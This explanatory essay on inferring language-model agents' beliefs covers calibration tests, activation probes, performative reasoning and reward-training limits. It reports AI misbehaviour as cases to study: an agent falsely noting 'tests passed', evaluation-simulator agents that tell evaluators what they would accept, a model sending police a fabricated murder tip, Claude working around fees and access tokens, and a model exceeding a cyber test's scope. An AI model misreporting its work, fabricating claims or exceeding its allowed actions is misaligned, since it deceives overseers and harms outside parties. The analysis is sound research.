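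A model that only converses also takes hardly any actions that we can compare with its words. The best evidence that a person is lying is that she acts against what she says. If a chatbot says in one conversation that a file is safe to delete and in another that it isn't, there may be no action to show which statement reflects its belief. An agent that acts outside the conversation gives us better evidence. If the repository agent writes "tests passed" and then spends an hour looking for the cause of a failed test, its actions are evidence that it doesn't believe its note. Smith and colleagues add that behaviour in realistic settings is often no easier to label, because it has more possible explanations than behaviour in a simple experiment.

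An operator using Bayes' rule to infer an agent's beliefs can treat a report as one more action. Suppose the agent writes "tests passed" in 95% of the runs in which it believes the tests passed. If it also writes this in 60% of the runs in which it doesn't believe it, because it wants its work accepted, the report multiplies the odds that it holds the belief by only about 1.6. If it does so in just 5% of those runs, the factor is 19. The operator can estimate these rates from trial runs in which the agent has plainly read a log showing a pass or a failure and has acted accordingly.

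### Beliefs that change with the context

Smith and colleagues found that a model may not hold the same belief in one conversation as in another, though investigators often assume that it does. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Gemini held on to the identity less firmly when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen or gave it a much less plausible character, which suggests that it was not just following instructions in the first case. In the far-fetched scenarios of a well-known honesty test, it almost always said who it was when they told it that it could stop role-playing.

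They conclude that a plausible prompt can change what a model takes to be true. A model that contradicts an earlier answer may therefore have been honest both times. For the same reason, the operator can't find out what her agent believed at one in the morning by asking in a new conversation at nine. The new conversation lacks the text the agent was working from, and her question may suggest that something went wrong.

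A long run makes this problem worse because the context keeps growing. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a shift in belief as a change in either what a model states or which action it takes after it accumulates more text. Reading and research can cause such a shift even when no one is trying to persuade the model. Measuring both statements and actions is useful because, if an agent's answers change during an overnight run but its choices don't, the answers are the less reliable guide to what it will do next.

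### Comparing stated probabilities with decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed a test of whether a model's reports match the beliefs it acts on. It needs no access to the model's internal activity and no assumption about what the model wants. It has four steps:

1. Give the model a case, such as a description of a patient, and ask for the probability that the patient has a certain disease.
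2. Give it the same case in a separate context and ask for a decision, so that its stated probability can't influence what it decides.
3. Over many cases, check whether the decision contains information about the truth that the stated probability leaves out.
4. Check whether the model's choices move in a consistent direction as its stated probability rises.

The third step, the sufficiency check, relies on the idea that a belief about the disease should sum up everything the model has gathered about it. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having the disease. It diagnoses the disease in 40 of them, of whom 20 (half) have it, and clears the other 60, of whom 10 (a sixth) have it. The stated probability was the same for all 100 patients, so the model was using information in its decisions that the 30% left out.

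A model can act on a mistaken belief, so the check tests what the report leaves out, not whether it is accurate. If half of the diagnosed patients and half of the cleared ones had been ill, the model would have passed even though the stated 30% was badly wrong.

A model that both answered and decided at random would pass the sufficiency check, because its decisions would contain no information at all. The fourth step, the monotonicity check, is there to exclude such cases. Yamin and colleagues gave the models three options: diagnose the disease, rule it out, or decline to decide. Each option a has a value d(a), which is how much better it is to choose it when the patient is ill than when the patient is well. If q(a, p) is how often the model chooses option a when it states probability p, then for any higher probability p′ we should find

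Σ q(a, p) d(a) ≤ Σ q(a, p′) d(a).

The values of d(a) are unknown, so the researchers sorted the stated probabilities into five groups and searched for any set of values that would make the total rise with the stated probability. Suppose ruling out scores 0, declining 0.5 and diagnosing 1. If a model chooses these 80%, 15% and 5% of the time in a low-probability group, its total is 0.125. If the shares in the next group up are 60%, 20% and 20%, the total rises to 0.3, so the choices have moved in the right direction. The researchers chose the values that made the smallest rise between neighbouring groups with different choices as large as possible, and recorded that rise.

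The test allows for a wide range of imperfect agents, including those that follow the noisy choice rule used for the maze runner. But it requires that an option's value depend only on the option and on whether the patient is ill. Without this limit, one could explain any model's decisions by saying that it liked diagnosing patients with that description, and no pattern of decisions would count against its reports.

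### What the models did

Yamin and colleagues used four diagnosis tasks. The tasks on structural heart disease and diabetes used real patient data, while those on fever and crying in children used statistical models built by an expert in pediatrics. They tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency check. To see how much this mattered, the researchers trained a program to predict who was ill, first using only the stated probability and then using both the probability and the decision. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the prediction error.

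| Model | Average reduction in error | Largest reduction on any task | Tasks with a clear rise in the monotonicity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 5% | 10% (heart disease) | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6% | 18% (heart disease) | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5% | 22% (heart disease) | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | About 30% (diabetes) | 2 of 4 |

These failures differ greatly in size. On diabetes, adding the decisions of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did not improve the predictions, although the statistical test still detected a dependence. By contrast, Llama's decisions on diabetes revealed a good deal that was missing from its stated probabilities.

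The monotonicity results were better. The choices clearly moved in a consistent direction in 9 of the 16 combinations. In 6 others, the data were compatible with no movement between some groups, and only Llama on fever clearly violated monotonicity.

An agent's belief should also stay the same when only the stakes change. Telling the models how their probabilities would be scored changed the answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 about as much as repeating the question did. It changed Llama's answers more than twice as much. All the models had trouble keeping their own probabilities consistent. A patient's overall risk should equal the average of the risks for each possible value of some further fact, weighted by how likely each value is, but the models' answers were often far from this average. Stated probabilities can therefore guide a model's decisions even when they are inconsistent with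 one another.

Newer models have replaced all those in the study, and the evidence suggests that the gap between reports and decisions has narrowed. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.6, on kidney disease, the bluffing game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 different questions about each case and tried to explain all its answers by one hidden number, its degree of belief. For the most capable models, a number inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well, putting 80 to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order. For the best models, a single probability stated by the model gave over 90% of this predictive power. When Smolin and Wilder repeated the sufficiency check using the inferred number, the average violation for highly capable models was below 5%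 of the rate at which the condition occurred.

### Why passing is not proof

Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both checks, its behaviour matches that of some roughly rational agent whose beliefs are the stated probabilities. They compare passing to a failed attempt to refute the report. The model may work in some other way and still behave like that agent on the cases tested, and a sophisticated enough deceiver could also pass.

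A model could pass both checks while understating every risk by half. Suppose it halves every probability before stating it, but decides using the original number. Doubling the stated number recovers the original, so no information is lost, and the stated number rises whenever the original does. The checks can therefore establish that a model's reports rank cases in the order on which it acts, but not that the numbers themselves are right.

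Decisions with a known threshold can reveal such a distortion. If an investigator tells the model to screen a patient whenever the risk is at least 20%, a model that halves its probabilities when reporting them will start screening at a reported risk of 10%. Smolin and Wilder used instructions like this and also expressed the same thresholds as bets. A bet that wins 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point otherwise breaks even at 20%. GPT-5.6 Terra switched close to the threshold in each version. Weaker models switched at different points depending on the wording, and often needed a higher probability before they would bet. This method is close to Savage's way of fixing a probability, but it also depends on how well the model follows the instructions.

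### Adapting the test to a long solitary task

Each of Yamin and colleagues' cases has a short description and a single decision, and that decision can't change whether the patient is ill. The repository agent spends hours gathering evidence, can choose to gather more, and changes the program its beliefs are about. Smolin and Wilder leave tasks with more than one decision to future work, so the operator would have to change the test in several ways.

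She needs many cases, because one night provides only one merge. She could save 200 states from different projects, each just before the agent has to decide what to do with a fix. The question for each state would be whether its code passes its tests. She can find out by running the tests on a copy of the saved code that the agent never sees. She has to use the saved version because the agent may later repair the code.

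She should also put the question to a copy of the agent that has all the text and notes from the run. Asking the working agent might remind it to run the tests, and a fresh conversation would lack the night's history. That history matters because two copies with the same weights and evidence can give different answers if they have reasoned differently along the way. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had produced.

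The agent has to make its decision before it learns anything new. If it opens the test log after the save and then merges, its decision will reflect information that the copy didn't have, and it will fail the sufficiency check even if the copy's report was perfect. So the operator should record only the first relevant step, and count running the tests as one of the options, much like declining to diagnose.

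Finally, the agent's goal has to stay the same across the cases. Suppose some fixes are urgent, and urgent fixes are also more likely to be broken. If the agent merges urgent fixes without checking them, its decisions will contain information about the tests because of what it wants, not because of a belief it hasn't reported. The operator can avoid this by giving every case the same deadline. She should also use saved states from both early and late in a run, in case the agent's reports and choices diverge as the text accumulates.

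Suppose that in 90 of the saved states the copy puts the chance that the code passes at about 80%. The agent merges 60 of these fixes, of which 54 pass, and runs the tests first on the other 30, of which 18 pass. The copy's figure is right on average, since 72 of the 90 pass. But 90% of the fixes the agent merged passed, compared with 60% of those it tested first, so the agent was distinguishing more reliable fixes from less reliable ones in a way that the copy's answers didn't show.

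*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares reports with actions step by step in a simpler solitary task. A small language model, gpt-oss-20b, had to find its way through a grid, collect a key and open a door. It saw the whole grid at every step but had no record of earlier steps. In three cases that the researchers examined closely, it walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the wall was there.

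The researchers also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points to see which move it favoured and what it reported about the grid. In 682 cases where the favoured move changed, at least one report changed between right and wrong only 14 times. The model went from a good move to a bad one in 161 cases, and all six of its reports stayed correct in 66 of them. The reports still helped to predict when the model was about to abandon a good move.

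Okcu and colleagues point out that a separate question may bring out information that the model didn't use in its decision. The model that walked into the wall could work out where the wall was, but that doesn't show that it took the wall into account when it moved. Similarly, if the operator restores a copy of her agent from last night and it answers that the tests never ran, she can't conclude from this alone that the agent knew they hadn't run when it merged. The answer is better evidence if, in the other saved states, the agent usually holds back a merge when its copy gives that answer.

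## Checking the agent's internal states

An operator who has access to the model's weights can examine what happened inside the model before the merge, instead of relying only on the answers of a copy of her agent. A language model turns each word of its text into a long list of numbers and transforms that list in a series of steps called layers. The numbers at each layer are called activations. If the program saved the text of the run, she can put that text through the same model again and record the activations without asking the agent anything.

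### What a probe reads

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from a model's activations, without receiving the text. To build one, the operator could collect 1,000 saved states, half from runs where the tests had passed and half from runs where they had failed. She records the activations just before the agent's next action, trains the probe on 800 of the states, and tries it on the other 200. If it gets 190 right, the activations carry information about whether the tests passed. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare probing to telling from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim.

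A probe may find information that the model does not use. For example, a probe could probably detect whether the dates in the test log are in British or American format, which need not affect anything the agent does. A powerful probe may also infer things that the model did not. If the activations represent each error message separately, the probe can learn that several errors mean a failed test, even if the model never combined them.

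### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal state is like a belief to the extent that it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means the state is mostly right about things the model should know. A state that indicates "passed" as often after a plain failure as after a success doesn't meet this condition. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, but truth is easier to check, and true beliefs would explain a model's success. The condition applies to the state's general record, so a model can meet it and still have a false belief about last night's tests.

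Coherence means that the decoded beliefs fit together and stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences with "not" to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. A state that marks both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" as true is not a belief about Paris. Coherence alone isn't enough, since a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent as one that tracked the truth.

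Uniformity means that the same kind of state marks truth in different subjects, so a state that marks it for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities fails. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found signs of this problem even within one subject, since the pattern that marked truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity largely for practical reasons. A model could track truth differently in each subject and still have beliefs in some sense, but investigators would struggle to read them. The operator needs her probe to work across different projects, but it matters little to her whether it also works for cities.

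The use condition requires the model to rely on the state, as it would on a belief, when deciding what to write. Suppose a model is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. Researchers alter the state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true so that it marks the sentence as false. If the model switches to the newspaper, it was using that state, but if it still recommends the umbrella, the state fails the condition. Use is the hardest of the four conditions to test, because what a belief makes a model do also depends on the model's other states. For example, true beliefs are as useful for lying as for speaking honestly.

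Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should persist over time. Some requirement of persistence seems necessary for an agent that works all night. If the decoded state switched between "passed" and "failed" every few minutes without new evidence, it could hardly explain why the agent merged a change at one in the morning.

### Decoding an agent's map of a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that did not interact with anyone. The model, gpt-oss-20b, received a grid drawn in text, with walls and a goal, and chose one step at a time.

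Before looking inside the model, Arghal and colleagues checked that it was heading for the goal and not just following a habit such as going right. They reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance. It was less reliable when they added a key that opened nothing. It picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves took it towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

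A probe trained to identify what was in each square got 75.7% of squares right on 11-by-11 grids. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted activations, got 39.1% right. Even on the largest grids, the first probe's predicted positions for the agent and the goal were less than two steps off on average, though it was worse at locating walls.

An investigator can use a decoded map to check whether a bad move made sense given how the agent seems to have represented the maze. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best available on its decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% were right on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's mistakes came from an imprecise representation of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

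There are reasons to be cautious about this. About 87% of the model's moves fit the real maze, which is more than fit the decoded map. On open ground, two of the four directions are often equally good, so a move that is wrong in the real maze can easily be right by luck on an inaccurate map. In mazes with no loops, where luck should help less, only 37.4% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. When the researchers allowed for several likely positions of the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real maze did, but allowing for several positions also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

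They also tried to change the model's moves by replacing its activations with ones recorded in a maze where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Replacing them at every layer did, but only when they replaced the activations for the description of the grid or those just before the answer. However, replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is much like giving it a different grid. The decoded map is fairly accurate, but these experiments don't establish that it meets the condition of use.

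The model could also see the whole maze at every step, so it never had to remember anything. In partly hidden mazes, it kept turning back and walking towards dead ends it had already seen, and the researchers left those mazes out of the study. The repository agent's supposed belief is about something it can't see when it merges, which is harder to study this way.

### The belief-action gap

Okcu and colleagues measured how far an agent's moves depart from its decoded beliefs. They recorded 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b over 200 runs through a single 9-by-9 grid with a key and a door. They used probes on the model's activations to estimate a probability q(s) for each possible state s, defined by where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also estimated how much the agent valued being in each state, g(s), from its choices.

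If T(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s, the belief-action gap of that action is

R = maxₐ′ Σ q(s) g(T(s, a′)) − Σ q(s) g(T(s, a)),

where both sums run over the possible states. The gap is the expected value the agent gave up by not choosing the best action under its decoded belief. It is 0 if the agent chose that action.

Suppose the probe gives a probability of 0.7 that the agent is in square A and 0.3 that it is in square B. Going up leads to a state worth 6 if the agent is in A and 1 if it is in B, while going right leads to a state worth 2 if it is in A and 5 if it is in B. The expected value of going up is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5, and that of going right is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.9. If the agent goes right, the gap is 4.5 − 2.9 = 1.6.

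An agent that knew which square it was in could go up from A and right from B, for an expected value of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.7. Knowing its position would therefore be worth another 1.2. Okcu and colleagues add the two figures to get the total expected loss, here 2.8. They calculated these quantities for the move the model chose when made to choose immediately, and again for the move it chose after reasoning in text.

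| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the true state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Entropy is 0 when the decoded belief is certain and rises as probability spreads over more states. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning brought the agent's actions closer to its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

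The worked case suggests that the rise in entropy could also explain some of the fall in the gap. If the probe became less certain and gave each square a probability of 0.5, going up and going right would both be worth 3.5. The gap would fall from 1.6 to 0 even though the agent had made the same move. The information may also have moved to where the probe couldn't read it. The probe found the agent's exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and only 13.1% afterwards.

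The researchers' estimates of what the agent valued were also rough. The agent had four possible moves, and in states left out of the fitting, the estimates correctly predicted 29.2% of its moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards. A large gap may therefore mean only that the researchers had misjudged what the agent valued.

### Changing the text and changing the activations

To find out what controlled the agent's moves, Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning and added a sentence saying its second choice was the correct move. They examined 201 cases in which the agent's eventual move was a different one. When the agent had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, the added sentence always made it prefer the named move. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, the sentence did so 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

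Changing the activations directly had much less effect. The researchers calculated a steering direction, a pattern of numbers associated with a particular move, and added it to the activations for the last few words of the reasoning. This produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same as adding a random pattern of equal size. Yet a probe could predict quite well how decided the agent was from the activations at this point. When the researchers replaced all these activations with those from another decision, the agent switched to that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

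Okcu and colleagues leave open the possibility that the agent was using the information there, because they tried only certain edits and had no steering direction known to work on this model for comparison. The effect of the added sentence is also easy to misread. "The correct move is up" is closer to advice than to a description of the maze, so the agent could follow it without changing its beliefs about where the walls are. A sentence such as "the square above is a wall" would be a better test. If the agent then avoided that square and planned a new route around it, the sentence would be working more like a belief.

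### Whether the agent believed in the wall

In the three cases where the agent walked into a wall that it had correctly reported when asked separately, the report suggests that it believed the wall was there. The collision suggests that it did not, because walking into a wall does not serve a desire to reach the goal. A follower of Stalnaker would look at the agent's dispositions, and one move is weak evidence about a disposition. If the agent nearly always went around walls, and went straight through the same squares when the walls were removed, it would be disposed to act as if walls were there, and the collision would be a lapse. People have such lapses too, as when someone who knows that her office has moved walks to the old building.

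A representationalist would ask whether information about that wall was available to whatever process chose the move. The model's report can't settle this, because the researchers obtained it by asking a new question. They compared reports and probes on 15 other decisions. The reports were right about the walls in every direction, while probes on the original activations were right between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction. Either the model worked out some of the answers only when asked, or the probes missed information that was already in the activations.

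The program also chose the model's words partly at random, so an unlucky word in the reasoning could have led to the collision. To test this, an investigator could rerun each decision a hundred times. If the agent avoided the wall in 95 of the reruns, the collision would look like a lapse, and the agent would seem to usually take the wall into account. If it hit the wall in 95, she should conclude that information about the wall wasn't guiding its choice in that decision.

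### Reasoning that continues after the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and an operator might read this text to find out what her agent believed. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text tracks changes in the model's internal state. They gave multiple-choice questions to two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and tried to predict each final answer from partial reasoning in three ways. They applied a probe to the model's activations, prompted the model to answer immediately, and had another language model judge whether the reasoning text so far had reached an answer.

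On general knowledge questions, the probe and the forced answers usually revealed the final answer long before the text did. In one example, a probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer to a history question with over 90% confidence from the start. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

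On graduate-level science questions, the text reader's progress was much closer to the probe's. The researchers compared how quickly the two improved as the reasoning went on, where a difference of 0 means they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on general knowledge and only 0.012 on science. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 on general knowledge and 0.227 on science. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports a similar mismatch across nine models and seven sets of problems. On average, the point at which a model settled on its answer matched its written reasoning on only 61.9% of steps.

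When DeepSeek-R1 appeared to change its mind in the text, the change was often genuine. It reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation about twice as often per step when the probe was not highly confident from start to finish. But these moments didn't reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's reading, so a sentence beginning "wait" doesn't show exactly when a model changed its mind.

Being able to predict the model's answer early is also not quite the same as showing that the model already believes it. A waiter may know what a regular customer will order before the customer has thought about it. The forced answers show the model was already disposed to give that answer, which on a dispositional view is part of believing it. The evidence of belief would be stronger if the model also used the answer for something else at that stage.

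The same separation appears when an agent chooses actions. In the key-and-door maze, Okcu and colleagues found that the model's preferred move typically became fixed about halfway through its reasoning. When the text stated a conclusion, the preference had nearly always become fixed earlier, usually by several hundred words or word fragments. Before becoming fixed, though, the preferred move changed six times on average, so the model was still deciding during the earlier reasoning. An operator who reads "I should check whether the tests passed" in her agent's reasoning can't assume that the agent was still undecided when it wrote that. She can cut the text off at that sentence and have several copies of the agent choose an action immediately. If they all merge the code, the agent had probably decided by then.

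### What rewarding correct answers cannot guarantee

Developers could avoid much of this work if they could train an agent to report its beliefs honestly. Friedl and colleagues prove that a broad class of training methods, which reward an agent for its answers, can't guarantee that it reports its own best guess.

The proof assumes that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that the agent is never wrong about what it directly observes. It also assumes that the developers can reward answers only on the basis of what they themselves observe. Finally, it assumes that when several agents perform equally well in every training situation, the training method is not biased toward any one of them and may produce any of them.

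Suppose an engineer trains an agent to judge whether code is correct, using only code that she can judge without error. The resulting agent could report whether it thinks the code is correct, or whether it thinks the engineer would call it correct. Both kinds of agent would give the same answers during training and earn the same rewards. After training, both are given code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. The honest agent says that the code is wrong, while the other says that the code is right, despite believing that it is probably wrong.

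Friedl and colleagues call the second agent an evaluation simulator. They prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a method that favors neither agent may produce the simulator. If the evaluator already makes mistakes in training, and the agent can learn to predict them, every agent that performs as well as possible is a simulator.

When the evaluations in training are perfect, the theorem still allows for an honest agent, because it covers what training "may produce" rather than what it will produce. A training method could also favour honest agents for reasons other than their rewards, for example by using evidence from their activations, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as future work. The theorem doesn't rule out discovering an agent's beliefs after training, either. It is also less of a problem for the operator, who can run the tests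 herself, than for someone who asks an agent about things she can't check.

Probe results can be ambiguous in a similar way. If people label the examples "true" and "false", and the examples include only claims that people judge correctly, a probe may learn to detect what people would call true rather than what is true. Looking inside a model helps only if investigators can distinguish the two, for instance by testing the probe on claims that people commonly get wrong but that the model has good evidence about.

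### Whether internal evidence depends on behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers who look for beliefs inside models are starting in the wrong place. A state can meet Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions and still not be a belief. It could be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, which is treating something as true for the purpose of acting. A lawyer planning a defence, for example, may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Like belief, acceptance affects what people do, applies to many subjects and has to be fairly coherent. But according to Friedman and Duede, belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and watch what the system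 does.

They add that what researchers find inside a model depends on the concepts they look for. In studies of a model trained on Othello, looking for "black" and "white" pieces gave very different results from looking for "mine" and "yours". Behaviour can suggest what to look for. Friedman and Duede borrow an example from neuroscience, in which researchers studied how electric fish react to disturbances in the electric fields they use to navigate. The researchers first applied signals to the whole fish. Only after watching fish hunt did they realise that prey produces much narrower signals, and by applying those they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

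Friedman and Duede therefore recommend running severe tests in many different settings. A severe test is one that a system would almost certainly fail if the claim about it were false. They accept that work on internal mechanisms can produce important results, but expect it to contribute less.

Representationalists have good reasons to look inside anyway. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that behavioural evidence about language models is limited, whereas "we have perfect internal access" to them. This access lets researchers run experiments that nobody can run on a person, such as changing a single internal state and running the model again, although they may see every number without understanding what the numbers do. The argument is weaker for agents than for chatbots, because behavioural evidence about agents is less limited.

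A stronger reason to check internal states is that the same behaviour can have different causes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates and whose recommendations depend on race, though it gives respectable reasons for them. Changing the race on an application would expose this, but only if someone thought to try it. A model that can tell when it is being tested could also behave well in every test. And a representationalist would not attribute a belief to a model, even if it behaved perfectly, unless the right kind of internal state produced the behaviour.

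Friedman and Duede are right that a probe can't establish by itself that it has found a belief, because someone has to choose its labels and the condition of use is about what the model does. Internal evidence is still useful once behaviour has shown what to look for, for example in distinguishing belief from acceptance. Suppose the repository agent merges code for a demonstration without running the tests, but runs them first when the code handles payments. That looks like acceptance, but an agent that was 90% sure in both cases could behave in the same way, because a mistake in the payment code would do more harm.

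A probe could help the operator separate these explanations. She would train it on projects where the stakes don't vary, check that it still works when they do, and confirm that changing the state it reads changes whether the agent runs the tests. She would then give the agent the same evidence about the tests in both projects. If the probe's reading stayed near 90% while the agent's behaviour changed, this would favour a steady belief with different stakes. If the reading fell from 90% to 50% when the code handled payments, the state would be varying with the stakes, as Friedman and Duede expect of acceptance.

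## Judging recorded cases of agents at work

Most people who ask what an agent believed have only a published account of what it did. Unlike the operator, they can't restore the agent, change a line in its notes and run it again. They can still check which explanations fit the account and work out what experimental results would distinguish between them.

### False notes in a Pokémon game

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a language agent that played an old Pokémon video game. The program running the agent kept a list of goals and a summary of the game so far in the model's prompt, and another instance of the same model offered guidance.

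At one point in the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink. In later remakes he wants a special item called TEA, which doesn't exist in the original. The agent was playing the original but became fixated on the TEA. Google's researchers say that such fixations were not uncommon. In the worst cases, which they call "context poisoning", false statements about the game spread through the goals and the summary. Undoing this could take a very long time, and meanwhile the agent might pursue irrelevant or impossible goals.

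The obvious explanation is that the agent believed the guard wanted TEA. The model had presumably learned about the remakes in training, which would give the mistake an ordinary source, as Dennett's rule requires. The notes then preserved the mistake, so the belief would belong to the whole program. To run the stored-note check, an investigator would have to remove the mistake from the goals, the summary and the guidance at the same time, because any remaining copy could restore the others. If the agent then started looking for TEA again, the mistake would be coming from the weights.

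Alternatively, the model may only have been repeating itself. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their text, and a line on a list of goals works much like an instruction. The report gives this explanation some support. One statement that spread through the agent's text was only a hope: "Then, hopefully the guard who is blocking the entrance might move." An agent that understood this was unlikely would have dropped the idea after a few failures. According to the report, such statements could lead the model to ignore common sense and repeat the same error.

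The agent also did things that are easier to explain by belief. Sometimes it deliberately let all its Pokémon faint when it could have tried to walk out. Fainting returns the player to the nearest Pokémon Center but costs half the player's money, so it makes sense if the agent believed there was no other way out. It is weaker evidence of that belief if the plan to faint was already written in the notes. Lack of skill doesn't explain everything either, since the model could solve a difficult floor puzzle in one attempt when its text was not too long.

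An investigator could tell the two explanations apart by having a character in the game mention that the guard will take any drink. The line about TEA had been working as a belief if the agent then corrected its notes and bought lemonade, and as a command if it copied down the remark but kept looking for TEA.

On Stalnaker's account, the agent believed that the guard wanted TEA for as long as it was disposed to search for TEA in whatever ways the situation called for. A representationalist would need evidence that the agent used the same information in a second task, and the report describes only one task. The agent's state fits poorly with what Schwitzgebel calls belief*, because the agent was so slow to respond to evidence. None of the social theories rules out the belief merely because no person was talking to the agent. But the guidance instance was no substitute for a critic, since the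 report lists it as one of the causes of the fixations.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's job was to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only in October, when Anthropic told them.

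Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions and the tip. The instructions barred the model from signing in or registering on any site, giving personal details, buying things and sending anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting a form. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", placing the sighting near a street named on the page. The page contained no description of the killer.

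The model may have sent the tip because it took the form for part of a test. Its task was to produce examples, and someone who thinks a form is a dummy may type anything into it. But the model may equally have thought the form was real and sent the tip anyway, perhaps because nothing on its list of prohibitions covered sending one. Or it may have had no view about who would read the tip, and just written the sort of thing people write in such forms. The tip's reference to a nonexistent description fits this last explanation well, since the phrase is common in tips and could not have come from the page.

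Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form among four kinds of unintended action. Fortune reports that the company attributes most of the behaviour it describes to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This explanation fits the cases where the model got round a fee or an access token better than it fits the tip, because no restriction blocked the model in that case.

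An experimenter could build an offline copy of the website and run the model on it a few hundred times. In some runs the page would say that detectives read every tip, and in others that the site was a demonstration and deleted whatever people typed. Suppose the model submits a tip in 40 of 100 runs on the original page. If it still submits in about 40 of 100 when the page mentions detectives, a belief that the form was a dummy probably didn't lead it to submit. If it submits in only 5, it might have believed the original form was a dummy, or it might not have considered whether the form was real until it read about the detectives.

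To tell these apart, she could stop copies that had just submitted a tip on the original page and ask them to list anything a colleague should follow up. Copies that believed the form was a dummy should consistently leave the tip out. If the model had no view about the form, whether they listed the tip would probably depend on how she worded the request.

Without such results, there is no good reason to say that Haiku took the form for a test. An interpretationist would note that "it fills in whatever form its rules allow" predicts the submission just as well. A functionalist would want evidence of a state about the form's readers that could have stopped the submission, and one submission can't provide it. It is much safer to make the more modest claim that the model took the page to contain a form for information about a particular murder, since what it wrote suited the form and used the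 street from the page.

Whatever Haiku thought about the form, its tip was not an honest mistake. If it had any best guess about whether it had seen someone near that street, the guess should have been that it had not. The case also counts against treating belief as a commitment that others can hold the speaker to. A detective could have asked the sender to back up the tip, so on Brandom's account Haiku had committed itself to having seen someone, but hardly anyone would say Haiku believed that it had.

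### An attack during a cyber test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests what advanced models can do. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on and Anthropic's safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations.

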